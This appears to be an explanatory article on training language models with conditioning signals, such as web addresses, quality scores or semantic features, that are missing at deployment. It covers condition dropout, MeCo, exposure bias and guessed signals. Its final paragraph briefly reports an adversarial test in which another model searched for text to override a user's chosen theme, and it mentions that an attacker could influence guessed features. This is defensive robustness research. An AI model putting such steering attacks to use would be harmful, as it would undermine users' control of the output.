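# Conditioning signals that a model has in training but not at deployment

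## What does it mean for a training signal to be missing at deployment?

Developers often train machine-learning models on examples that include extra information about the output, such as which website a text came from, how well a reviewer rated it, or how many points a game-playing program went on to score. This kind of extra input, beyond the ordinary context, is called a conditioning signal. It is easy to supply in training because the output already exists and a person or a program can inspect it. At deployment, when people use the model, the output does not exist yet, so nobody can look up the source of a paragraph, for example. The slot that held the source in training has to hold something else or be left empty.

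Language models, for example, learn by next-token prediction. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and training raises the probability of the token that actually followed. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) keeps this method but puts each document's web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text. The paper's motivating example is the Apple executive Tim Cook, who appears online in both serious biographies and jokes that Tim doesn't cook anymore. In training, the domain gives the model evidence about which kind of page will follow. When a user types only "Tim Cook" at deployment, the model doesn't have that evidence.

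### Kinds of signal

The simplest kind of signal that is missing at deployment is an outcome. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, collects rewards and learns from them. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and the return is the total reward from one episode, such as a game. A developer with recorded games can train a policy on them with each game's final return as an extra input, but the return of a game that nobody has played yet is unknown. Similarly, the score that a grading model gives to a finished text is unknown before the text is written.

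Other signals record a judgement of the output. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) gave web pages a quality label, a score for educational value. The score came from a small statistical model fitted to 410,000 pages that a large language model had graded from 0 to 5. Politeness in translation, discussed below, is also a judged attribute.

Provenance covers a document's web address, date, language or country of publication. It usually comes with the document, so nobody has to compute it from the text. It is still missing at deployment because text the model has yet to write has no source, although a user can make up a plausible one.

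Developers also take signals directly from the target, such as a few keywords, the correct answer to a question, or an embedding of a picture (a list of numbers that summarises what the picture shows). Embeddings matter most for diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. These networks are trained to remove noise that has been added to real pictures. To generate a new picture, they start from pure noise and remove it step by step. During training, an embedding of the real picture is a strong hint about what it looked like before the noise was added.

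An oracle signal is any signal computed in training from the true output or its outcome, and it can leak the answer. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) split documents into short segments and gave their language model a list of the semantic features in the upcoming segment. In use, the model has to predict those features itself, and the finished 3-billion-parameter version then answered 35% of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. An older version scored 92% when it received the features of the true continuation. As Castillo and colleagues point out, the higher score reflects leakage, because features of the upcoming text include features of the answer.

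### Why anyone trains on such signals

Developers usually add these signals in training because they make prediction easier. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a large open model, gives this reason for putting a string in front of each training text that states its content type, language, domain and source. The end of a web address often summarizes the page, so Fan and colleagues attribute part of the faster fall in training loss to copying from the address.

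The models also seem to learn faster, which matters more than easier prediction during training. Gao and colleagues trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model with domains, and then briefly without them, and it matched the average test performance of a standard model on 33% less data. Fan and colleagues found that the detail of the signal matters. Quality scores in three coarse steps gave no noticeable speed-up, but with the same scores at ten times the resolution, a model matched a 100-billion-token baseline after 60 billion tokens.

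The other reason is control, since a user can steer the output of a model that has learned how text varies with its source. *MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) gives the example of the question "When does the school year start?", to which September is a good answer in the United States and a bad one in Australia. Mukherjee and colleagues trained models from scratch on identical news articles, with or without each article's address, country and continent in front, then named the country to both models at test time. At 3 billion parameters, the scores moved toward the locally right answer in both of two contrasting countries for 24.1% of question pairs if the model had trained with this source information, and for 21.4% if it had not. The training therefore helped a little, but most of the switching came from naming the country in the prompt.

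### What the model does and does not have to learn

Write x for the context, y for the output and c for the signal. Probability theory ties the prediction without the signal to the prediction with it:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, c) · p(c | x), where the sum runs over all values of c.

The first factor on the right is the prediction once the source is known. The second is the probability of each source given the context alone. An ordinary language model never receives c, so to predict well it has to get the whole sum right, which includes inferring the kind of document from the prompt. A model that always receives c has an easier task, because its loss depends only on p(y | x, c) and it need not learn p(c | x). Gao and colleagues also left the domain tokens out of the loss, so nothing in that part of training rewarded a good guess at the source. If the slot for c is left empty after such training,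 the loss has never constrained what the model predicts.

Castillo and colleagues use the same identity to draw a conclusion about control. In an ordinary model, whoever writes the context can change p(c | x), so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make the model write that way too. When c is supplied directly, the prediction no longer depends on p(c | x).

Suppose half of all training pages come from an encyclopedia and half from a joke forum. After the words "Tim Cook", the next word is "is" with probability 0.9 in the encyclopedia and 0.2 on the forum. For simplicity, we treat all other next words as a single outcome. The loss in bits is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome.

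Given the source, the best possible model predicts 0.9 on encyclopedia pages, with an average loss of 0.47 bits, and 0.2 on forum pages, with an average loss of 0.72 bits. The average over both is 0.60 bits. Without the source, the best possible model predicts the average, 0.55, on every page, and its loss rises to 0.99 bits, close to the 1 bit of a coin toss.

The gap of 0.40 bits is the conditional mutual information between the next word and the source, given the context. This is the information the signal adds to what the prompt already provides. The gap is smaller when the prompt contains more evidence about the source, falling to about 0.09 bits if the earlier text makes the encyclopedia 95% likely. A wrong signal can increase the loss more than a missing one. A model that receives the encyclopedia label on every page, including forum pages, has an average loss of 1.58 bits.

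Castillo and colleagues prove the general version. Their training loss is the sum of an entropy, which no model can get below, and a penalty for the distance between the model's predictions and the true probabilities. The minimum loss is the entropy of the text given the context and signal if the model uses the signal, and the entropy given the context alone if it ignores the signal. The difference is exactly the conditional mutual information between the text and the signal given the context. At deployment, a signal that the model predicts from the context carries no information beyond the context, so the minimum loss returns to the entropy given the context alone, and any error in using the predicted signal adds to it. The model's output still depends on the signal, so the signal can still be used to control it.

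Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) report a result consistent with this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*. They generated sentences from a family of random grammars and used the choice of grammar rules as the label. Training with labels substantially lowered the test loss when the test also supplied them, but made no significant difference when it did not. None of this contradicts the data savings that Gao and colleagues report. They measured performance on question-answering tasks, which need not follow the average loss, and a floor on the loss limits only how low it can finally get, not how much data it takes to get there.

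### Condition dropout and the politeness experiment

In condition dropout, the developer gives the blank slot a meaning by replacing the signal with a special empty value, the blank condition, in a random share of training examples. One network then learns p(y | x, c) from the examples with a signal and p(y | x) from the rest.

An early example comes from machine translation. German has a familiar "you" (du) and a polite one (Sie). English does not mark the difference, so the English sentence often leaves the choice open. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016), in *Controlling Politeness in Neural Machine Translation via Side Constraints*, wrote rules that identify the form of address from the German side of 5.58 million pairs of film subtitles, and appended the result to the English side as one extra token. This token is an oracle signal because it is computed from the German translation, which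 does not exist yet when a new sentence needs translating.

They showed each label with probability 0.5 and redrew the choice on every pass through the data, so that the network would not rely too heavily on the label and would still translate well without one. They also gave neutral sentences, in which nobody is addressed, a random label at the same rate. The network could learn from these sentences to ignore the label where it is irrelevant.

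The equal rate matters because if the blanks had fallen mostly on informal sentences, the blank itself would have become a label for informality. *Amortized conditional inference under changing parameter information in small-angle X-ray scattering* (2026) states the principle formally for a close relative of diffusion models that estimates some physical quantities while others are known. If the choice of what to hide is independent of the data, the ideal model trained this way gives the correct conditional distribution for every pattern of known and unknown quantities that occurred in training. This result assumes unlimited data. With a finite training set, the model can be more accurate for some patterns than for others.

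The politeness experiment tested several ways of filling the slot on the same trained model. The test set was 2,000 subtitles whose English contains "you". BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, and higher is better.

| Label supplied | Polite | Informal | Neutral | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 351 | 1,471 | 178 | 20.7 |
| Always polite | 1,728 | 64 | 208 | 17.9 |
| Always informal | 28 | 1,831 | 141 | 20.2 |
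| Label of the human translation | 567 | 1,272 | 161 | 23.9 |
| (Human translation itself) | 524 | 1,047 | 429 | – |

The model scored higher with no label than with the label fixed at either value, and 3.2 points higher with the true label than with no label. A user who knows how the characters should address each other can supply the label and get some of that 3.2-point gain, which is the use Sennrich and colleagues had in mind. A program that has only the English text can't rely on getting it.

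With the label left blank, the output was also biased toward the informal form. When it addressed someone, it was polite 19% of the time, compared with 33% in the human translations. A plausible reason is that translation software searches for a highly probable sentence, and the informal form was more than twice as common in the training labels. Even the polite label didn't guarantee a polite translation, and "You foolish boy" still came out informal because the English words suggested informality so strongly.

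### A model that always needs its label

Three years later, by contrast, *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) trained a much larger language model without ever leaving the label blank. The model had 1.63 billion parameters and was trained on 140 gigabytes of text, and every sequence began with a control code, a short label for its source or style. The codes included Wikipedia, Books, Reviews (which a star rating could follow) and the names of Reddit forums. For web pages, the full address also came before the text.

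Even invented addresses could steer what the model wrote. Given a CNN address about a US president meeting a British prime minister, the model wrote about Bush and Blair when the date in the address was 2007, Obama and Cameron when it was 2014, and Trump and May when it was 2018.

CTRL has no blank condition, so someone must always choose a code. It was not trained to predict p(c | x), the probability of a code given a text, but Keskar and colleagues could recover it with Bayes' rule. They scored a text under each code, multiplied each score by the code's assumed frequency, and compared the results. They assumed all codes were equally common, because the true frequencies favoured the biggest sources too heavily. The results were sensitive to small changes in the text. Adding a full stop to "Global warming is a lie" changed its most typical source from a forum for simple explanations to one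 for unpopular opinions. The method also needs one scoring run per candidate, which is practical for a list of sources but not for every possible web address.

### What can go in the empty slot

Faced with a signal that does not exist yet, developers and users have these options:

- They can leave it blank, which is safe only if blanks also occurred in training.
- They can have a model guess it from the context, at the risk of exposure bias, the mismatch that arises when a model trained on true inputs must run on predicted ones.
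- The user can set it, as with CTRL's codes or the polite form in German.
- The developer can fix it at a favourable value, such as the best quality label, or a high return in the case of a return-conditioned policy.
- The developer can transfer what the model learned to one that never takes the signal as input, which makes the signal privileged information: a teacher has it in training and the deployed student does not.

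## What happens when the metadata is left off?

A language model can come to depend on the web addresses in front of its training documents. Gao and colleagues trained 1.6-billion-parameter models on 160 billion tokens of web text and averaged their accuracy over ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A standard model, trained without addresses, scored 55.7%. A model trained with the web domain before every document scored 50.3% when the test prompts had no domain.

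### Removing the address before training ends

Their remedy is MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". During the first 90% of training, a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" comes before each document, and the loss counts only the document's own tokens. In preliminary runs, including the address in the loss slightly lowered the test scores. During the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on new documents without addresses. The rest of the training setup stays the same, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, keeps declining as planned.

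After a cooldown of 16 billion tokens, the MeCo model scored 56.7% on prompts without an address. The cooldown removed the 5.4-point deficit and put the model one point ahead of standard training.

Gao and colleagues also tried mixing the two kinds of document at random throughout training, with an address on 90% of them. This method, condition dropout at a rate of 10%, gave 56.4%. So most of the recovery comes from including some plain documents, and saving them for the end adds at most 0.3 points. Doubling the cooldown to 20% made almost no difference (56.8%), and 30% was slightly worse (56.2%).

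That 0.3-point difference is hard to interpret because Gao and colleagues trained each model only once. To estimate the noise, they repeated the last 10% of the standard run on three separate sets of data, and the average scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. That estimate leaves out variation from different random starts. They also used about 1,000 questions per test, which alone gives each average a standard error of roughly half a point. Comparisons between models are more precise when the models answer the same questions.

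The one-point gain over standard training is easier to believe, since there were also gains of 1.1 and 0.8 points on two other collections of web text. The gain was smaller at other model sizes, at 0.2 points for 600 million parameters and 0.6 for both 3 billion and 8 billion.

A standard model needed 240 billion tokens to match MeCo's 56.7%, so the one-point gain amounts to a 33% data saving. The longer standard run was still better at predicting text, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 12.9, against 13.3 for MeCo. The addresses helped the model answer questions without making it better at predicting plain documents.

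### Why random addresses work as well as real ones

To test whether the model benefits from information about the kind of site a page comes from, Gao and colleagues replaced each domain with its own random string, such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0". The average was again 56.7%. A random string shows which pages share a source but not what kind of source it is, so the grouping alone was enough for the whole gain.

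The groups have to be fairly small. When the label was only the last part of the domain, such as "org", the score fell to 56.2%. Rare sites matter too. Keeping the most frequent 0.2% of domains and marking the rest "unknown" gave 56.4%, even though the frequent domains cover 42% of the documents. The groups don't have to be sources, however. Short topic descriptions, such as "technology leader biography", written by another language model gave 56.6%. Gao and colleagues included these only for analysis, because producing them took about 1,500 GPU hours, roughly as much as training the 1.6-billion-parameter model.

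They offer two hypotheses about why grouping helps. One is that the model may learn which groups are worth learning from and prioritise them. In support, they cite Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2024), who trained models on a mixture of synthetic biographies and unrelated text. Adding a special token in front of the biographies made the models memorise more of their content. Allen-Zhu and Li argued that the token helped the models recognise a source rich in knowledge, much as a web address might. However, their experiment had only two artificial sources, which were much more clearly separated than sources on the web.

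The second hypothesis is that the labels help the model organise what it learns, without ranking the groups by quality. The random strings don't show whether this is right, because a model could learn that a particular string tends to come before reliable text.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect metadata to reduce the number of training examples needed. Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora (2025) studied training in which helpful extra text appears in the context but not in the loss. According to *URLs Help, Topics Guide* by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), Zhu and colleagues proved that such training can need exponentially fewer examples, provided the model can already use information in its context. Large reductions are therefore possible in principle, but a developer can't infer from this result how much web addresses would help.

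### Putting an address back

The cooldown doesn't erase what the model learned about web addresses, so a user can still add one to the prompt. Gao and colleagues made up an address for each test, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a set of science questions, and did not try alternatives. The invented addresses raised MeCo's average score from 56.7% to 57.2%, but the standard model's only from 55.7% to 55.8%.

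Those prompts each contained five solved examples before the question. When Gao and colleagues removed the examples, the choice of address mattered much more. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, MeCo scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% with www.factmonster.com (a real trivia site) and 53.6% with boards.4chan.org (a forum known for offensive content). With five examples in the prompt, an invented quiz address had added only 1.4 points on the same test. A plausible explanation is that the solved examples already identify the text as a quiz, so the address adds less information.

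When the models generated text freely after the address en.wikipedia.org, an automatic classifier also rated the text as less toxic than what they generated with no address. The effect was stronger for MeCo than for the standard model.

This kind of steering depends on the meaning of the address, but the gain in data efficiency does not. The name factquizmaster.com probably works because it resembles the names of real quiz sites, and a model trained with only random strings as labels couldn't use that resemblance. A developer who only wants to train on less data can use any labels that group documents consistently, but one who also wants to steer the model needs labels that people can read and write.

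### Short prompts in an artificial language

The CommonsenseQA result suggests that a missing label hurts most when the prompt is short. Higuchi and colleagues studied this in artificial languages, where they knew the source of each sentence exactly.

Each sentence starts as a single symbol and grows in five rounds. In each round, rules replace every symbol with two or three new ones, so a finished sentence has between 32 and 243 symbols. Each round has two possible sets of rules, and a coin flip picks one for each sentence. The five flips together select one of 32 grammars, and their results are the sentence's metadata.

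Higuchi and colleagues trained models with the results of zero, one, three or all five flips in front of each sentence and mask tokens in the remaining places. Throughout training, they also masked all five places in a random half of the sentences. At test time they masked all five places in every sentence, so the models had already been trained on this kind of input, unlike Gao and colleagues' model, which always received an address.

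To test whether the models could infer the grammar on their own, Higuchi and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict the coin flips from each model's internal activations. After five symbols, the classifiers performed at about chance on models trained with three or five labels, but clearly better on the model trained without labels. By 50 or 100 symbols, most of this gap had disappeared.

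They then gave each model the start of a sentence and let it write the rest. The table shows the share of sentences that were grammatical, meaning that the pooled rules of all the grammars could have produced them.

| Labels in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| One | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Three | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
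| Five | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Given five-symbol prompts, the models trained with three or five labels almost always failed. By 25 symbols they had caught up, and the models trained with one or three labels did better than the model trained with none. The model trained with all five labels never clearly beat the one trained with none, so more metadata did not always help, even with long prompts.

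Higuchi and colleagues explain this with the two factors of the mixture identity. To continue an unlabelled sentence, a model has to infer the grammar from the prompt, p(c | x), and then continue correctly under that grammar, p(y | x, c). Labels make the second skill easier to learn, but the model gets less practice at the first because the label gives the grammar in half of its training sentences. A long prompt contains enough evidence for even a poorly practised model to infer the grammar, so the model can benefit from its improved second skill. With a short prompt, the grammar is hard to infer, and a wrong guess makes the rest of the sentence wrong.

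One result doesn't fit this explanation well. On unlabelled sentences, all the models predicted the next symbol equally well at every position Higuchi and colleagues measured. At position 5, the loss was 0.8867 for the model trained with no labels and 0.8866 for the model trained with five. The researchers suggest that the decline in one skill and the gain in the other cancel out. But the two would have to cancel almost exactly at every position, including early ones where the inference is supposed to fail. Two models that predict each symbol equally well should also generate sentences that are about equally grammatical, yet one scored 0.81 and the other zero.

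The way the models generated sentences may be part of the reason. For prompts of one symbol, the model with one label scored 0.2 with a spread of 0.4, which is exactly what one perfect run and four complete failures would give. A model could produce such all-or-nothing results if it always wrote the most probable continuation. A change in the probabilities too small to affect the loss could then turn a valid sentence into an invalid one for every prompt. If so, the drop to zero exaggerates how much the predictions got worse. However, the classifier results, which don't depend on how the models generate sentences, also point to a weakness on short prompts.

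### Do the two findings conflict?

Gao and colleagues found that training with metadata helps models that later run without it, but Higuchi and colleagues found that it can severely harm their performance. Prompt length explains much of the difference, since the main scores for MeCo, Gao and colleagues' method, were measured using long prompts with five solved examples.

Fan and colleagues tested this on real text in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. For 90% of the documents, they put the full web address between two marker tokens, and for the rest they left the markers empty. They also left the markers empty in the tests. With five solved examples in the prompt, the model averaged 47.8% over nine tests, compared with 46.7% for a model with standard training. With no examples, the averages were 46.9% and 46.7%.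 As in the grammar study, the gain appeared only with longer prompts.

Shorter prompts did not cause anything like the collapse in the grammar study, though. When the prompts had no examples, models trained with quality scores (45.8%) or with topic and format labels (46.3%) scored slightly below the standard model. Even a question without examples contains a good deal of English, which is probably a better clue to its likely source than five symbols are to which of 32 grammars produced them. A web address also determines much less about a text than a list of grammar rules does.

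Mukherjee and colleagues found no penalty on longer text. They also trained models on news from a single continent and measured their perplexity on new articles. Models given the source information only in training did better than models that never had it, though worse than models that had it in both training and testing. Every article kept its title, and most words in an article follow plenty of earlier text, so the models had other evidence to use.

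A cooldown might also protect against the weakness on short prompts, because it ends training on text that has no metadata to identify its source. Higuchi and colleagues mixed their blanked sentences in throughout training and did not test a cooldown. Fan and colleagues trained their own MeCo model, but its results give little support for the idea. It scored 46.2% without examples, half a point below standard training, and 46.7% with five examples, the same as standard training.

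They report that they did not reproduce the MeCo result, and suggest differences in data, models and testing software as possible reasons. In their experiments, random mixing beat the cooldown by 1.1 points on longer prompts, whereas Gao and colleagues had found the cooldown ahead by 0.3. Both groups found that models can gain from addresses and then work without them if some of the training documents have none. The groups disagree on whether those documents should come last.

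### Which labels help, and where to put them

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* concluded that only web addresses speed up training. Adding a quality score alongside the address cancelled the gain, lowering the average to 46.1%. Fan and colleagues revised that conclusion in *Beyond URLs* after trying more detailed labels. One of these replaced 576 fixed combinations of topic and format with a free-form description, such as "healthy cooking, personal blog". A model trained with these descriptions matched the standard model after 80 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

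They also tried putting labels after the document. The table gives average scores with five solved examples in the prompt and no label.

| Label in training | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, three levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, detailed | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format, 576 combinations | 46.7 | 46.7 |
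| Topic and format, free-form | 47.3 | 47.3 |

Fan and colleagues counted labels placed after the text in the loss, because the model has to predict them instead of using them as hints. With this arrangement, no signal is missing at deployment, since a prompt without a label looks just like the beginning of a training document. It also directly trains p(c | x), which labels in front seem to neglect. However, the model is trained on this prediction only at the end of each sequence, not on the short openings that caused trouble in the grammar study. The best labels after the text saved about 20% of the training tokens, compared with about 40% for the best labels in front.

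More detailed metadata helped when it came before the text, but more detailed quality scores were a disadvantage when they came after it. The model learned to predict the detailed scores very accurately. Classifiers trained on its activations identified a document's quality slightly better than with three-level scores, but identified its topic less well. Fan and colleagues therefore suspect that training focused too much on the scoring task.

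Different parts of an address also contribute different things. The average was 47.2% with only the domain in front, 46.9% with only the part after the domain, and 47.7% with the whole address. The part after the domain made the training loss fall almost as fast as the whole address did, despite its lower average, so a fast-falling loss was a poor guide to how useful a label would be. On other data, Gao and colleagues saw almost no difference between domains (56.7%) and full addresses (56.8%). For local news, Mukherjee and colleagues found that the address alone gave most of the benefit and that country and continent labels added little. Many addresses already reveal the country, through endings such as .jp or the name of a local newspaper.

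Combining labels gave no lasting benefit, either. A model that received both an address and a detailed quality score learned faster at first, but its advantage had disappeared by the end of training. A model given the address before the text and a three-level quality score after it did no better than one given the address alone.

Surprisingly, the average rose even with labels that carried no information about the text. It reached 47.1% when Fan and colleagues put the same five made-up tokens in front of 90% of all training sequences, while a pair of empty markers left it at 46.7%. Although the five tokens never changed, the model learned to use them differently depending on the text, for example by giving one of them less attention in high-quality documents. At least part of the benefit of metadata may therefore come from having extra tokens to work with, and not from the information they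 carry.

### A large model and a follow-up in 2026

*Step 3.5 Flash* used metadata at a much larger scale, in a model with 196 billion parameters trained on 17.2 trillion tokens. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model also had to predict the string that describes each text. *Step 3.5 Flash* then removed the string from the loss but kept it in the context, on the hypothesis that the model had already learned how to use it.

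Because the string comes before the document, predicting it can teach the model how common each kind of document is, but not how to recognise the kind from the text. The appendix that describes the strings doesn't compare the model with one trained without them. Their use shows that a developer of large models considered the method worthwhile, but not how much the strings helped.

Li, Cai and Shen (2026) ran a more direct test in *KoCo*. They trained the finished 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on 8 billion more tokens, with three tags in front of each document. The tags described the document's source (such as academic or personal), its type of content, and how long its information was likely to stay valid, from "ephemeral" for stock prices to "evergreen" for mathematics. A separate language model with about 4 billion parameters chose the tags after reading the document's address and text.

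Li and colleagues then tested without tags, on a partly different set of ten tests. The original MeCo model scored 52.4%. Further training on plain text lowered this to 51.6%, while the same amount of training with the tags raised it to 53.5%. They also trained smaller models from scratch and report that tags sped up learning by about 30%, again in tests without tags.

Li and colleagues conclude that each of the three tags contributes something different. The evidence is thin, because leaving out any one tag lowered the average score by only 0.02 to 0.16 points, about as much as Gao and colleagues' scores varied when they repeated the end of the same training run. Fine distinctions between the tags mattered more when Li and colleagues put them back into the prompt. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, suitable tags raised the score from 36.6% to 40.4%. The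 original MeCo model scored 36.1% with a made-up address for a fact-checking site and 36.3% without it.

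## What happens when the signal is guessed?

A developer can have a program predict the missing signal and give the model the prediction as if it were true, instead of leaving the slot empty. Some predictions will be wrong, and a model trained only on true signals has had no reason to learn to allow for errors. This is a form of exposure bias, a problem best known from language models that generate text based on their own earlier output.

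### The original problem

In ordinary training, a language model predicts each word from the true words before it, but at deployment it predicts from the words it has already written. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, explained that an early mistake then becomes part of the input, which may look like nothing in the training data. This makes the next word more likely to be wrong too, so errors can build up along the sentence.

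Their remedy, scheduled sampling, trains the model with some of its own words as input. Before each prediction, the training procedure randomly chooses whether the previous word in the input is the true one or one sampled from the model. The probability of choosing the true word starts high, because an untrained model would supply nonsense, and falls as training goes on. The word to predict is the same either way.

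They tested this on 5,000 pictures that needed captions. CIDEr measures agreement with human captions, and higher is better.

| Previous word during training | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Always the true word | 89.5 |
| Increasingly the model's own word | 92.1 |
| Increasingly a word picked at random | 90.9 |
| Always the model's own word | 49.7 |

A team using scheduled sampling won a captioning competition that year. But using random words in place of the model's own guesses gave about half of the gain, even though random words don't resemble the model's mistakes. Some of the benefit may come from making the model less dependent on the previous word. Scheduled sampling also helped on a grammar task with only 40,000 training sentences, but Bengio and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had reduced exposure bias or ordinary overfitting.

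The method can also be slow. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that the program has to sample the words in order, because each choice depends on the earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues saw no slowdown because their recurrent networks already read one word at a time. Transformers, which most language models now use, process all the words of a training text at once, and they lose that advantage if they have to sample.

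### Huszár's objection

A more basic problem is that scheduled sampling rewards the wrong predictions. Suppose half the training phrases are "bread butter" and half are "salt pepper". In one "salt pepper" example, the program replaces "salt" with the model's own sample, "bread". The target is still "pepper", so the model learns that "pepper" can follow "bread".

If the coin picks the true word half the time, the best prediction after "bread" gives "butter" a probability of 0.75, although the correct probability is 1. If the model always reads its own samples, the best prediction gives "butter" a probability of 0.5, and the first word has no influence on the prediction.

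*How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (Huszár, 2015) proved this for any pair of symbols. As the share of true symbols falls to zero, the model with the lowest loss gets the frequency of each symbol at each position right but ignores the symbols before it. Such a network would only need to count how many symbols it had written. For shares between zero and one, the optimum lies between this model and the correct one. More data doesn't help, because the objective has the wrong minimum.

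Huszár suspected that the captioning system did well because its developers stopped training before it reached this optimum. *Professor Forcing* (2016) accepts the objection but adds that scheduled sampling made generated sequences more robust in experiments, which suggests there was a real problem to fix. The objection is also weaker when the rest of the input nearly determines the answer. If a picture clearly shows a dog on a beach, the correct next word depends less on the word before it.

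### How a guessed signal differs

A guessed conditioning signal creates the same mismatch, but the program often makes only one guess per output. If it labels a page as a joke forum when the user wanted an encyclopedia, the model writes a joke, though it can still be a good joke. Errors build up only if later guesses depend on earlier ones.

Wrong guesses don't distort the overall mix of outputs if the program guesses each label with the right frequency. In the earlier two-source example, "is" follows "Tim Cook" with probability 0.9 in the encyclopedia and 0.2 on the equally common joke forum. A program that sees only "Tim Cook" can toss a fair coin to choose the label. The model then writes "is" with probability 0.55, as a perfect model without labels would. If the program always chose the likelier source, text from the other would never appear, even if that source accounted for 40% of real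 pages.

Picking the label at random works for generating text, but not for predicting the next word of a particular page. The random label is right only half the time, and the loss is 1.50 bits, compared with 0.99 for the best prediction without a label.

### How accurate does a guess need to be?

Suppose a program knows more than the prompt contains, for example which site the user came from, and guesses the source correctly on a share q of pages of each kind. A model trained on true labels trusts every guess completely. Its average loss is

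q × 0.60 + (1 − q) × 2.40,

where 0.60 bits is the loss with the right label and 2.40 the loss with the wrong one. A model trained on the program's guesses learns to discount them. At 80% accuracy, it predicts "is" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.76 after the encyclopedia label, and 0.34 after the forum label.

| Accuracy of the guess | Loss if trusted as true | Loss if trained on guesses |
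|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 0.99 |
| 60% | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| 70% | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 90% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

With no label, the loss is 0.99 bits. Trusting a guessed label gives a higher loss than this when the guesses are less than about 78% accurate. A model trained on guessed labels never does worse than 0.99 bits, since it can learn to ignore a useless label.

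A developer can get the same 0.86 bits at 80% accuracy without retraining by running the original model once with each label and averaging the two predictions, with a weight of 0.8 for the guessed label and 0.2 for the other. This takes little compute for two labels but is impractical for thousands, and it requires a good estimate of how reliable the guesses are.

Training on guesses also weakens the label's effect on the output. A user who supplies the true source to the guess-trained model gets a loss of 0.68 bits instead of 0.60, because the model still predicts as if the label had a 20% chance of being wrong. The effect is stronger when the program guesses from the prompt alone. The guess then adds no information, so the best possible model ignores it. Huszár's objection takes a different form here, because the predictions are correct for deployment but the user can no longer control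 the output by changing the label.

### Summaries with predicted guidance

Automatic summarisation shows how far a guessed signal can fall short of the true one. In *GSum*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained a model to summarise news articles, with important sentences from the article as an extra input. For training, they used an oracle signal, choosing the sentences that overlapped most with the human summary. For new articles, a separate model picked the sentences.

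The measure was ROUGE-1, the word overlap with a human summary. A comparable model without guidance scored about 42. The guided model scored about 44 with predicted sentences and about 55 with oracle sentences. *CTRLsum* (He, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) used keywords instead of sentences, and scored about 44 without keywords, 46 with predicted ones and 65 with oracle ones. In both cases, predicted guidance gave less than a sixth of the improvement that oracle guidance gave.

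The oracle scores aren't a realistic target, since words chosen for their overlap with the human summary reveal part of it. It is more surprising that predicted guidance helps at all, because the program predicts it from the article, which the summariser already has. The best possible model would gain nothing from such guidance, but real models fall short of that ideal. Choosing what to include and then writing the summary may be easier than doing both at once.

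Dou and colleagues also found that training on oracle sentences worked better than training on predicted ones. The model learns to follow oracle sentences because they are a reliable clue to the summary. It learns to rely less on predicted sentences, much as the guess-trained model above learned to discount its labels. Training on oracle sentences can therefore be worthwhile despite the mismatch with deployment, if the predictor is good enough.

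### A language model that predicts its own features

In summarisation, the program predicts the signal once per article. Castillo and colleagues' language model needs a new prediction for every segment of text, because it receives a list of semantic features describing the next segment. An additional output layer scores 844 features at each position, and each feature's highest score within a segment serves as its prediction for the next segment. The model then treats around a dozen of the highest-scoring features as present and about as many of the lowest-scoring ones as absent.

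The finished 3-billion-parameter model averaged 0.317 on six tests when it ran on its own guesses and 0.349 when it was given the true features. An older version scored 0.630 with the true features. Castillo and colleagues had fine-tuned that version without data meant for running on its own guesses, so it may have learned to rely more on the features, but other parts of the fine-tuning also changed between the two versions.

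Their smaller models give a better idea of how much guessing lowers scores. At about 400 million parameters, the model with features averaged 0.154. An ordinary model of nearly the same size averaged 0.221, and one with an identical text-writing part but no feature input averaged 0.213. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, the three scored 20.8%, 30.0% and 29.0% respectively, where random answers would get 25%.

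The 3-billion-parameter model scored slightly lower than a comparable open model, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to repeated training data. Repeated data doesn't explain the gap at the smaller size, where all three models trained on the same documents for the same number of steps. Errors in the guessed features are a likely cause, although the model also had to learn to predict those features.

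In return, the user gets a signal that is hard to override. At full strength, the user's chosen features completely replace the model's guesses. When another language model searched for text that would remove a chosen theme from the replies, the 3-billion-parameter model kept 92% of its theme score. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a stronger open model that received the theme as an instruction in the prompt, kept 26%. But the protection applies only to features the user sets. The model guesses any others from the text so far, so an attacker who controls that text might be able to influence them. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge this but expect such an attack to need access to the model's internals.

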